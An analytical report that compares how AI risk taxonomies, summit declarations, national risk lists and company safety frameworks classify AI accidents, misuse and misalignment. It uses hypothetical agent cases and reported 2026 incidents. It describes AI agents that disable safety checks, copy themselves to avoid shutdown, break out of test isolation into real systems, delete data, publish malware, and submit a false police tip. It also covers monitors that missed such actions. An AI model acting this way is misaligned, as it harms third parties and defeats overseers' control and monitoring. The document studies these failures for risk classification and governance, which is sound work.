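The repository is a taxonomy built from other taxonomies. For *The AI risk repository*, Slattery and colleagues searched seven preprint servers and an index of academic papers in April 2024 for documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. The search, citations and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 records. The reviewers used software that learned from their decisions to put the records most likely to be relevant first, so they could stop after screening 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

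The team has since added 31 more documents based on recommendations. Version 4, announced in December 2025 in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), added nine frameworks, including Chin's. The March 2026 version of the repository paper counts 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The documents include *TASRA*, the Center for AI Safety's overview and the first two editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, but not the paper by Shah and colleagues. The team left out taxonomies limited to one industry or one kind of risk, and anything not in English.

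Five researchers copied the risks in their original wording. Three then assigned labels based on how each risk's authors had presented it. One person coded each risk and discussed it with the team when necessary. About 86% of the risks had enough detail to assign the labels for cause, and 87% had enough to assign the label for kind of risk. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether independent users would choose the same labels.

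### The two taxonomies

The causal taxonomy adapts Yampolskiy's scheme and has three fields. "Entity" records whether an AI system or people caused the risk through a decision or action. "Intent" records whether the risk was an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. "Timing" records whether the risk arose before or after deployment. Each field has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases.

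| Field | Shares of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 20% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

The most common combination, at 18%, is deliberate human action after deployment. Unintentional harm by an AI system after deployment comes second, at 14%.

The domain taxonomy started from the six groups that Weidinger and colleagues published in 2022. When the team tried these on a sample of 100 risks, the most common misfits were technical failures and security weaknesses in AI systems, so they added a seventh group. The final version has 24 subdomains in seven domains:

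1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors and misuse
5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The last domain is the largest, with 26% of the risks.

The domains are supposed to describe hazards and harms, leaving causes to the other taxonomy. This works for discrimination, which is a harm whatever caused it, but not for accidents, because "failures and limitations" describes what went wrong with the system rather than what happened to people. If a system failure caused a power cut, for example, that label would not show that anyone lost power. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool for labelling real incidents. Because the domains had no categories for physical injury, financial loss or damaged property, Mylius added a separate scale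 that rates the severity of ten kinds of harm.

### Own goals and lack of capability

Two of the six subdomains in the seventh domain divide up most of the behavior at issue here.

"AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" covers systems that act against ethical standards or the wishes of their designers or users. Typical causes are reward hacking (much the same as proxy gaming) and learning the wrong goal in training, as the agent that ignored the moved coin did. Such a system may also deceive people or seek power, but the definition does not require this, so the boat that circled its targets would qualify.

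"Lack of capability or robustness" covers systems that do not work reliably under varying conditions. Slattery and colleagues describe four situations in which this can happen: the system lacks a skill, it meets conditions unlike those in its training, it receives disturbed or hostile input, or its designers made an error or left out a safeguard. Because of the last situation, the category can include some organizational accidents, although its name sounds purely technical.

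The two subdomains overlap on ethics. One example of lacking capability is a hospital system that sets treatment priorities efficiently but cannot weigh principles such as justice. Its decisions also conflict with ethical standards, and such conflict is part of the other subdomain's definition.

The two subdomains are similarly common in the literature. "Own goals" accounts for 7% of the risks and appears in 49% of the documents, while "lack of capability" accounts for 8% and appears in 56%.

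The coding of earlier taxonomies depends heavily on their wording. The Center for AI Safety's overview has a category for organizational accidents, yet the coders recorded nothing from it under lack of capability. They did use "governance failure", which may include those accidents. They recorded the interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report* under "overreliance and unsafe use" but not under lack of capability, and did the opposite with the 2025 edition. Lawyers were relying on AI-invented precedents when both editions appeared, but the report's emphasis had shifted from users' expectations to the AI system.

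### What "intentional" means for an AI system

The repository defines intent by the goal of whichever entity caused the risk, and that entity can be an AI system. In ordinary speech, a harm is intentional if a person meant to cause it. Originally, when the team turned Yampolskiy's scheme into labels, they treated an AI system that became dangerous by itself as an unintentional risk. They rewrote the definitions of intent after two coders found them too vague.

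Under the final definition, 51% of the risks in the "own goals" subdomain are labeled "AI" and "intentional", and 6% are labeled "AI" and "unintentional". In the "lack of capability" subdomain, the figures are 3% and 50%. An AI system that hides its aims from its developers would usually count as an intentional risk, even if everyone involved would have stopped it.

The 35% of risks that the repository labels intentional is therefore not a measure of malicious use. Filtering for "AI" and "intentional" also doesn't reliably find harm that no person wanted, because the intention can be a programmer's, as in one of the paper's examples, a system that someone has programmed to deceive.

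In Behavior D, an agent switches off a safety check to finish its job, and a payment system fails as a result. The agent expected the check to be off but presumably did not expect the payment system to fail. The definition therefore allows a coder to choose "intentional" by treating the disabled check as the risk, or "unintentional" by treating the failed payments as the risk.

The choice matters because "AI, intentional, after deployment" also describes behavior E, the agent that copies itself to avoid shutdown. None of the causal fields records whether the agent's goal was to escape control or only to finish a task. The repository puts power-seeking and proxy gaming, which Hendrycks and colleagues list separately, in the same subdomain.

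### Labels on recorded incidents

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. Mylius's tool uses an AI model to read the reports on each incident, summarize them, and assign causal and domain labels. A second step rates severity from the summarized harms alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. The tool also saves a short reason for every label.

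The database's page on this scheme gives totals for 988 incidents. The model attributed 699 to AI systems, 281 to people and 8 to neither. It labeled 560 unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 "other". The largest domain was "malicious actors and misuse", with 283 incidents, followed by "AI system safety, failures and limitations", with 261.

Of those 261 incidents, 253 came under lack of capability or robustness, leaving at most eight for the rest of the domain, including "own goals". The two subdomains are almost equal in the literature, but the ratio among recorded incidents is more than 30 to 1. AI systems with conflicting goals may have caused little harm so far. Another possible reason is that news reports often contain no evidence about a system's goals, which would make lack of capability the default label. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the model assigned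 this label, together with "AI" and "unintentional", to the Replit database deletion.

The intent labels are harder to explain. At least 127 intentional incidents must have "AI" as their entity, even if all 281 incidents attributed to people and all 8 attributed to neither people nor AI were intentional. No more than eight of these AI incidents can belong to the "own goals" subdomain. In most of the others, a person probably used or designed a system for a harmful purpose, and the labeling model labeled the system as the cause. If so, the combination of "AI" and "intentional" usually means something different in the incident data than in the "own goals" risks from the literature.

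The current tracker, described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, covers 1,600 incidents. About half are labeled intentional, and the Initiative still ranks malicious actors first among the domains and AI system failures second.

### Agreement between coders

The best evidence on whether people and models apply the labels alike is a small pilot in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two experts independently labeled ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on consensus labels. Eight AI models labeled the same incidents. On the causal labels, every model matched the consensus more often than the two experts had matched each other. On the subdomains, some models fell short of the experts' level of agreement by about one incident. The experts agreed only moderately on the legal risk level under the EU's AI Act (0.56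 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and less on the severity of harm (0.31).

The comparison somewhat overstates the models' performance. If two experts agree on 60% of labels and settle each disagreement in favor of one of them, they will match the consensus on an average of 80% of labels. A model that matches it on 70% beats the 60% baseline but does worse than the experts' average. The sample also included only two incidents from the AI system failures domain, too few to test the boundary between "own goals" and "lack of capability".

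*The AI Model Risk Catalog* reports a larger test, which used descriptions of risks rather than incidents. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the risks that the repository team had coded by hand, and it chose the same domain, out of seven, 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches were defensible. For example, one source described the risk from "an ideal system if used for a purpose unintended by its creators". GPT-4o classified this as misuse, while the repository team had placed it under AI system failures. The researchers also used GPT-4o to label 869 incidents, so similar differences could affect counts of real events.

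### Several labels, one choice in each field

Separate fields let the repository record both what two events share and how they differ. The researchers intended neither the flipped reward sign at OpenAI nor the boat race behavior, and both happened in training. The repository can record these similarities and still attribute the flipped sign to people and the boat's behavior to an AI system. A scheme that allows only one heading per event would lose either the similarities or the difference.

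Within each field, however, the coder has to pick one value. Slattery and colleagues say that the domains overlap, but their coders put each risk in the single most relevant one. When more than one value applies in a causal field, the coder can choose "other". This avoids a misleading label, but it discards information about the most complicated cases. In the "own goals" subdomain, 34% of the intent labels are "other". The fatal Uber crash would be a good candidate for "other" under entity, because it involved both software and a brake that engineers had disabled. Slattery and colleagues accept that assigning a risk to people or AI simplifies harms that arise when the two interact.

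The single-category problem therefore moves into the coding rules, where it is harder to notice. A reader who sees "unintentional" in a spreadsheet can't tell whether the coder meant the disabled check or the failed payments.

The scheme can also be used without forcing a choice between labels. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the 24 subdomains as a checklist for public documents from 200 large companies. It recorded separately whether each company acknowledged each risk, so one company could have many labels. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment. The June 2026 update proposes a similar approach for incidents, in which a model scores the relevance of every domain. Behavior D could then score highly on both "own goals" and "lack of capability". Distinguishing it from behavior E would still require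 an additional field for the agent's apparent motive.

### Labels for the five behaviors

All five behaviors happen after deployment, unless the copying in E takes place during a test.

| Behavior | Entity | Intent | Most likely subdomain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: invented precedent | AI | Unintentional | False or misleading information |
| B: overloaded power line | AI, human or other | Unintentional | Lack of capability or robustness |
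| C: destructive compound | AI | Unintentional | Lack of capability or robustness |
| D: disabled safety check | AI | Either | Own goals, or lack of capability |
| E: copy on another server | AI | Intentional | Own goals |

In case A, a coder who focuses on the lawyer could choose "overreliance and unsafe use" and attribute the risk to a person. Case B fits the MIT repository better than the international report's five groups of failures, because the repository's "lack of capability" label includes missing safeguards. It is unclear whether to code the entity in case B as AI or human, because the agent overloaded the line but people had failed to tell it about the maintenance.

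C could also come under "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". That subdomain includes weapons development and allows for harm through "failure in the AI system", though two-thirds of the risks in it are labeled "AI" and "intentional". The user's harmless purpose rules out malicious use.

The labels for D are the same whether the result is a lost file or a failed national payment system, because neither taxonomy measures severity. Mylius's additional scale would distinguish the two outcomes.

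## Summit declarations and government risk lists

The MIT repository can attach several labels to one event. By contrast, a declaration that dozens of governments must agree on usually has room for only a sentence or two about risk, and any risk those sentences omit is left unclassified. None of the texts discussed here is legally binding.

### Bletchley: misuse and control

The best-known wording comes from the first AI Safety Summit, held in England in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union wrote that substantial risks may arise from "intentional misuse" or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

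In the Bletchley Declaration's second phrase, "unintended" applies to problems of control, not to harm in general. The power grid agent (behavior B) was under its operator's control and doing what the operator wanted when it burned out the line. It lacked a maintenance record, which is not a problem of control or alignment. The phrase fits the agent that switched off a safety check (D) much better, because that agent disregarded an instruction. This was a control problem even though the agent was not seeking power. The phrase therefore covers more than "loss of control" in the strict sense, but it leaves out a system that follows its instructions and causes harm because it lacks a fact.

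A few lines later, the signatories described a broader potential for catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional", that stems from the models' most significant capabilities. The destructive compound (C) could qualify, since designing new substances is a significant capability. The overloaded line would be hard to include, because a much simpler controller with the same gap in its information could have caused the same damage.

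The declaration also mentions risks in "domains of daily life" such as transport and health, and the signatories welcomed work on these in "existing fora". They therefore acknowledged unintended harm but gave it no category of its own. When the UK government summarized the agreement for the press, it repeated the two categories of misuse and control.

### The Hiroshima code

Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, the G7 countries published a longer list of risks in a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The code came from the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI, and is the strongest evidence that governments included accidents in their risk lists.

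In it, the G7 governments call on developers to test their systems for risks to security, safety and society, "whether accidental or intentional". They then name seven kinds of risk that deserve attention:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking capabilities
- risks to health and safety, including the effects of "system interaction and tool use"
- models that copy themselves or train other models
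- societal risks, such as bias and breaches of privacy law
- threats to democratic values and human rights
- an event that sets off a chain reaction, with effects on up to "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community"

The health and safety entry gives the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure as an example. The entry is about the effects of using tools, which an honest agent can also cause, although "interfere" may suggest sabotage. The chain-reaction entry does not depend on motive either. Most of the list is organized by what gets damaged, much like Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 harm-based scheme, so it includes accidents without a separate heading.

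Other parts of the code deal with unreliable products. Developers should publish their systems' significant limitations and unsuitable uses, watch for incidents after release, and keep records of those reported. A developer that warned power companies not to run its agent without maintenance data would be following this advice, and the warning might well have prevented behavior B.

Under the code, developers should share information about "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". The code builds on the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and in OECD usage "AI actors" are the people and organizations involved with an AI system, not the system itself. The passage therefore does not describe D, though it is easy to misread that way.

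The code's main weakness is that it requires little of developers. They "commit to devote attention" to the seven risks "as appropriate", so a developer that tested only for weapons and hacking could argue that it had met the commitment.

### Seoul: weapons and evaded oversight

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* at the AI Seoul Summit. The statement begins with the need to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks" but describes only two severe risks. The first is that a model might meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The second is that a model might have a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself without permission.

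Neither description covers an accident in which the AI system stays within its permissions. The ministers wrote that severe risks "could" take these forms, so they did not rule out others. Their criteria for assessing a model also include its limitations and "the broader system into which an AI model may be integrated". An assessor applying these criteria carefully would ask what the grid agent knows about the grid. The word "accidents" appears once in the statement, in a passage on the benefits of AI, where the ministers hoped AI would help keep people safe from "disasters and accidents".

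The UK government co-hosted the summit, and its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, has an even narrower focus. Its summary of the plan for risk thresholds gives biological and chemical weapons as the example.

At the same summit, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), does not list types of risk. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks "focused on severe risks" and to set thresholds at which such risks would be intolerable. They would choose the thresholds themselves, with input from governments and others.

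The companies also agreed to consider the "foreseeable use and misuse" of their models. Accidents such as the overloaded line happen during ordinary, permitted use, so a company could cite the word "use" as a reason to set a threshold for accidents, but the text does not require it to. More companies have joined since, according to the UK government's official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

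### B, C and D under Hiroshima and Seoul

The two texts give different results for the same behaviors, although every G7 country also took part in the Seoul statement.

| Behavior | Hiroshima code | Seoul statement's severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| B: overloaded power line | Included, as a risk from tool use and physical systems | Not included |
| C: destructive compound | Probably included, as an accidental risk or a chain reaction | Included only indirectly |
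| D: disabled safety check | Included, if it endangers people or starts a chain reaction | Included, as evasion of oversight |

The Hiroshima code covers B even if the power cut is local, because the agent was controlling physical equipment. If the cut spread across a city, the code would also cover it as a chain reaction. B is neither of the severe risks in the Seoul statement, no matter how many people lose power.

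Example C is harder to classify. The G7's entry on weapons covers AI that makes them easier to develop, but this user did not want a weapon. Its entry on chain reactions would fit if the compound escaped and spread. The Seoul ministers were worried about a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon, and a test for that ability might flag the research system. The obvious response would be to restrict the system to trustworthy users, but that would not help here because this user is trustworthy.

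D is the one case that the Seoul statement describes more precisely. An agent that disobeys instructions by switching off a check is getting around a safeguard, and the ministers did not require it to have any further aim. They also included a model's "propensity" to evade oversight, which a developer could find when the only damage is a lost file, before the agent has access to a payment system. The Hiroshima code depends more on the damage. The failed payment system would qualify as a chain reaction in an entire field of activity, but the lost file would probably not fit any of the code's risks.

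### Paris and New Delhi

Later summits did not fill the gap. Most of the language about specific dangers disappeared instead.

The French and Indian hosts of the Paris summit in February 2025 focused on access to AI, jobs and energy use. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the text sent to EU governments just before the summit, has a short paragraph on trust and safety. In it, the participants praise the two earlier summits and promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity". This could cover an invented court precedent (A), but hardly a burned-out power line. The United Kingdom and the United States did not sign the statement. A British government spokesperson said it did too little on national security, which is a separate issue from malfunctions.

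The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi has no category of harm, whether deliberate or accidental. Its endorsers call for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" and note the importance of understanding "potential security aspects". The word "robust" is their closest reference to reliability. A separate part has "Resilience" in its heading but is mostly about the energy and natural resources that AI consumes.

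Critics found the declaration too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from nine days before the declaration, already had the same paragraph on security, so the vagueness was not a last-minute compromise.

### The White House accord

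On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

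The companies promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of their models, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. The named risks appear in the first layer. According to WebIndia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways".

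This last promise goes further than Bletchley's wording because it covers what a model does, whatever the reason. An agent that breaks into a website because it misunderstood its task would violate it, as would one that is trying to escape. D would also be a violation if the agent used a password that nobody meant it to have. If the agent's ordinary permissions were enough to switch off the check, the signatories could dispute whether the access was unintended.

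The promise does not cover B. The power company wanted the agent to have access to the grid, and the agent did its job badly while using that access. The phrase "areas like" shows that the list of threats is not complete, but every threat on it concerns security.

The signatories also wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence that "the technology is operating as intended", which is nearly the definition of reliability. However, the auditors will assess only whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, so if a company has no controls against ordinary errors, they will have none to examine. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These standards may clarify the scope of the audits.

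### National lists in the UK and China

The British government's risk lists resemble the Bletchley Declaration. *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the government published shortly before the summit, has societal harms, misuse and loss of control as its three main headings. The government used nearly the same three in its February 2024 response to a consultation on AI regulation, but called the last one "autonomy". An accident with the power grid could go under societal harms because no other heading fits, though the discussion paper's main examples there are a degraded information environment, disruption to jobs, and bias.

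Chinese documents devote more space to accidents. A national standards committee on cybersecurity published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* as official guidance, not law, in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The 2024 edition separates risks inherent in the technology, which include unreliable output and poor robustness, from risks that arise when people apply it. The second group includes wrong decisions by AI systems in fields such as energy, finance and transport, where they could threaten people's safety and property, which matches B almost exactly. The same passage also includes failures caused by improper use or outside attacks, so the category covers harm to the physical world and the economy, only some of which is accidental.

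The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) goes further and has a heading for accidents. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, wrote it for developers of general-purpose AI. It is not a government document. Its four kinds of severe risk are misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. The accident heading covers operational failures, misjudgments by a model and improper operation by people, all in safety-critical settings. B clearly belongs there, as would a disaster that began with an operator's understandable error, a case that thezvi thought Google DeepMind's four areas had missed.

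The framework has a heading for accidents, but Shanghai AI Laboratory's technical report applying it to current models covered nothing that the framework would class as an accident. The report covered seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between systems.

### Why the category is often missing

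The summit texts include no reasons for their omissions, so the explanations below are inferences from the wording and the circumstances.

Oversight is the least likely explanation for the lack of an accident category in the Seoul statement. The G7 governments had written "accidental" into the Hiroshima code, and all seven later joined the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul statement. The Seoul ministers also welcomed the interim edition of the international scientific report, published a few days earlier, which had a section on products that fail to work as people expect. An accident category was therefore available to them. Some drafters may still have carried over Bletchley's pair of risks without thinking about what it excluded.

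A better explanation for the Seoul statement is that the ministers were looking for dangerous capabilities. They wrote about "defining and measuring" capabilities that could pose severe risks, and planned to agree on thresholds for them. Evaluators can test whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent. They can also test whether it tends to get around safeguards, which may be why the statement includes D. But testing a model can't show them that a power company will fail to send it a maintenance record. This approach tends to exclude even very large harms if they depend on where people use a model. It does not fully explain the omission, because the ministers listed limitations and deployment contexts among their criteria but described no severe risk that arises from them.

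The drafters may also have expected other authorities to deal with accidents. Bletchley's reference to existing fora supports this, as does a British government white paper of March 2023, which had asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles to AI in their own sectors, beginning with safety, security and robustness. The Paris and New Delhi texts need no special explanation, because they omit nearly every kind of harm. A declaration was unlikely to be specific if China, Iran, Russia and the United States could all endorse it.

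Leaving accidents to sector regulators is sensible for B, since an energy regulator can require load limits, but less convincing for C, where no regulator would know what to limit. The policy also has a weakness when many industries rely on copies of the same model. Banking and energy regulators could each approve that model for their own sector without having to consider what happens if it fails in both on the same day.

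## Company safety frameworks and system cards

Banking and energy regulators usually see an AI model only after someone deploys it in their sector, but the company that built it can test it earlier and decide what safeguards it needs. Companies record the results in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which risks require special precautions, and in system cards, which each describe one model's abilities and behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal of evidence that their models sometimes take harmful shortcuts to finish a task, but the thresholds in their frameworks, and in Google DeepMind's, concern other dangers.

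### Risks that carry thresholds

A threshold usually concerns what a model can do. For example, if a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, the company should have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. All three companies promised at the Seoul summit to set their own thresholds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories". A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on regular risk reports. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), describes Anthropic's changes to the policy's thresholds for automated AI research and for new chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists three risks under misuse and covers misalignment and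 machine learning research together in another section.

| Company | Latest version | Main risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 15, 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research; misalignment in high-stakes settings |
| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; machine learning research and misalignment |

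Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026, that it was rewriting its framework because the document no longer suited the systems it was building. OpenAI was still applying the old thresholds on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity.

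None of the three frameworks has a heading for errors, and none covers the agent that burns out a power line because nobody sent it a maintenance record (behavior B). They would cover the destructive compound (C) only if the same model could also help somebody make a weapon.

Recklessness without a hidden aim is harder to rule out because it may count as misalignment. Anthropic comes closest to covering it. In a 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic considered only "sabotage", meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and left out milder misalignment such as sycophancy. Its August 2026 report is broader and addresses known misalignment separately from misalignment that Anthropic may have missed. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that any catastrophic harm from it would probably be mitigated. The report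 would therefore cover a reckless model, but these arguments concern overall risk and do not limit how often a model may act recklessly.

Google DeepMind's heading is narrower than it looks. Google DeepMind (2025) expanded its framework that September to address misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. An agent could do that without any hidden aim, simply because the control obstructed its task. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also adds "Tracked Capability Levels", which prompt a proportionate assessment when a risk becomes significant but has not yet reached a critical level. These levels give earlier warning about capabilities and do not measure carelessness.

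OpenAI has a second list of "Research Categories", for risks it does not yet understand or cannot test well enough. The Decoder names autonomous replication, which matches the agent that copies itself to avoid shutdown (E), and bypassing safety mechanisms, which resembles the agent that switches off a check (D). Neither category has a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, does list loss of control among its risk areas. OpenAI wrote it to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) said the older framework was still the foundation.

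### Break-ins during testing

In 2026, several models damaged or entered real systems during their developers' tests. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards when its models got past their isolation controls. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* groups this incident with "other misaligned model activity". Constantin also attributes it to a lack of monitoring, because OpenAI had underestimated what the models could do.

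Anthropic then searched its own records. On July 30 it disclosed that its Claude models had entered outside systems in three incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It later found a fourth. In each incident, the model was doing an exercise that required it to break into a simulated target and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

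Anthropic first said the incidents were closer to "operational failures" because the models kept describing the internet as part of a simulation. In an assessment published on September 9, Anthropic withdrew that reading and classified the behavior as two kinds of misalignment. "Recklessness" is a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. "Biased reasoning" is interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

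Its main evidence came from rerunning the models from points within the original transcripts and changing what they saw. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behavior, although the model acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Better information would therefore have helped with Opus 4.7, as it would with an ordinary mistake, but correcting the facts would not have been enough for Mythos 5.

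Shah and colleagues would probably call both cases misalignment, as they did with the share-trading system whose training had favored a convenient belief. Anthropic looked for a comparable cause in its own training and found biased reasoning in some runs, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

The incidents also fit the definition of harm without power-seeking fairly well. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Mythos 5 did look for cryptocurrency, but it did so to pay for something it needed for the exercise.

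OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the organization's incident monitor, attributes the break-ins to a "malfunction" caused by badly configured test environments. The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. Calling the incidents an "operational failure" or, in this sense, a "malfunction" suggests fixing the open connection, while calling them "misalignment" suggests fixing the model. Anthropic accepts both explanations. It believes that isolating the tests would have prevented the incidents, and that Claude should behave properly when other defenses fail.

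The open connection cannot explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in a separate test, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 still went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations.

### Tests of destructive and reckless behavior

After the break-ins, Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. The exercise could be solved only by going outside the systems the model was supposed to attack, so the model could either give up or do something harmful. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic calls the lower rate concerning but is unsure how much it means. The newer models acted harmfully only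 after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an earlier test of how often models behaved destructively during ordinary programming in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The rate was 18% to 25% for Mythos Preview and 40% to 48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. These figures come from "prefill" conditions, in which researchers write the beginning of a model's output and let the model continue. They are useful for comparing models but do not show how often customers would encounter destructive behavior.

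Monitoring of actual use gives much smaller numbers. The same summary reports that Mythos Preview circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (single outputs), and that monitors found clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than 0.0002%. At a large company, even the first rate could mean nearly a thousand cases in ten million completions. Both rates also count only what the monitors recognized. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's claims about a simulation led them to classify it as having no real consequences.

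OpenAI tests its safeguards on similar behavior, which it calls "misaligned actions". In July 2026, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had overstepped, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, a model found that a resource it had been using was gone. It began exploring other machines and tried, without a good reason, to enter some that belonged to other employees.

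Anthropic's risk reports contain similar cases. NDTV reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without authorization and taken risky steps in coding tasks without asking permission.

### Anthropic's October disclosure

The break-ins happened during hacking exercises, so they are a poor guide to behavior in everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes milder behavior in more ordinary tasks. Claude had run commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained restricted or paid data, and got around limits on a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins.

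In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model submitted a message claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police website marked the tip as spam. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

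Anthropic calls all these cases "unintended model actions", and most of them "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) quotes its definition of "persistence", which covers cases in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The word is gentler than "recklessness" and describes what the model does without explaining why. But Anthropic treated the behavior as more than a simple mistake. It compared the severity of these cases with that of the break-ins "from an alignment and security perspective", and said it was changing its training to reduce "further misbehavior".

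The word "persistence" does not fit the murder tip very well, since no restriction blocked the model from using the form. The model may have treated the page as practice material, in which case it did not understand where its text would go. But it also made up a witness's memory, which a missing instruction does not explain.

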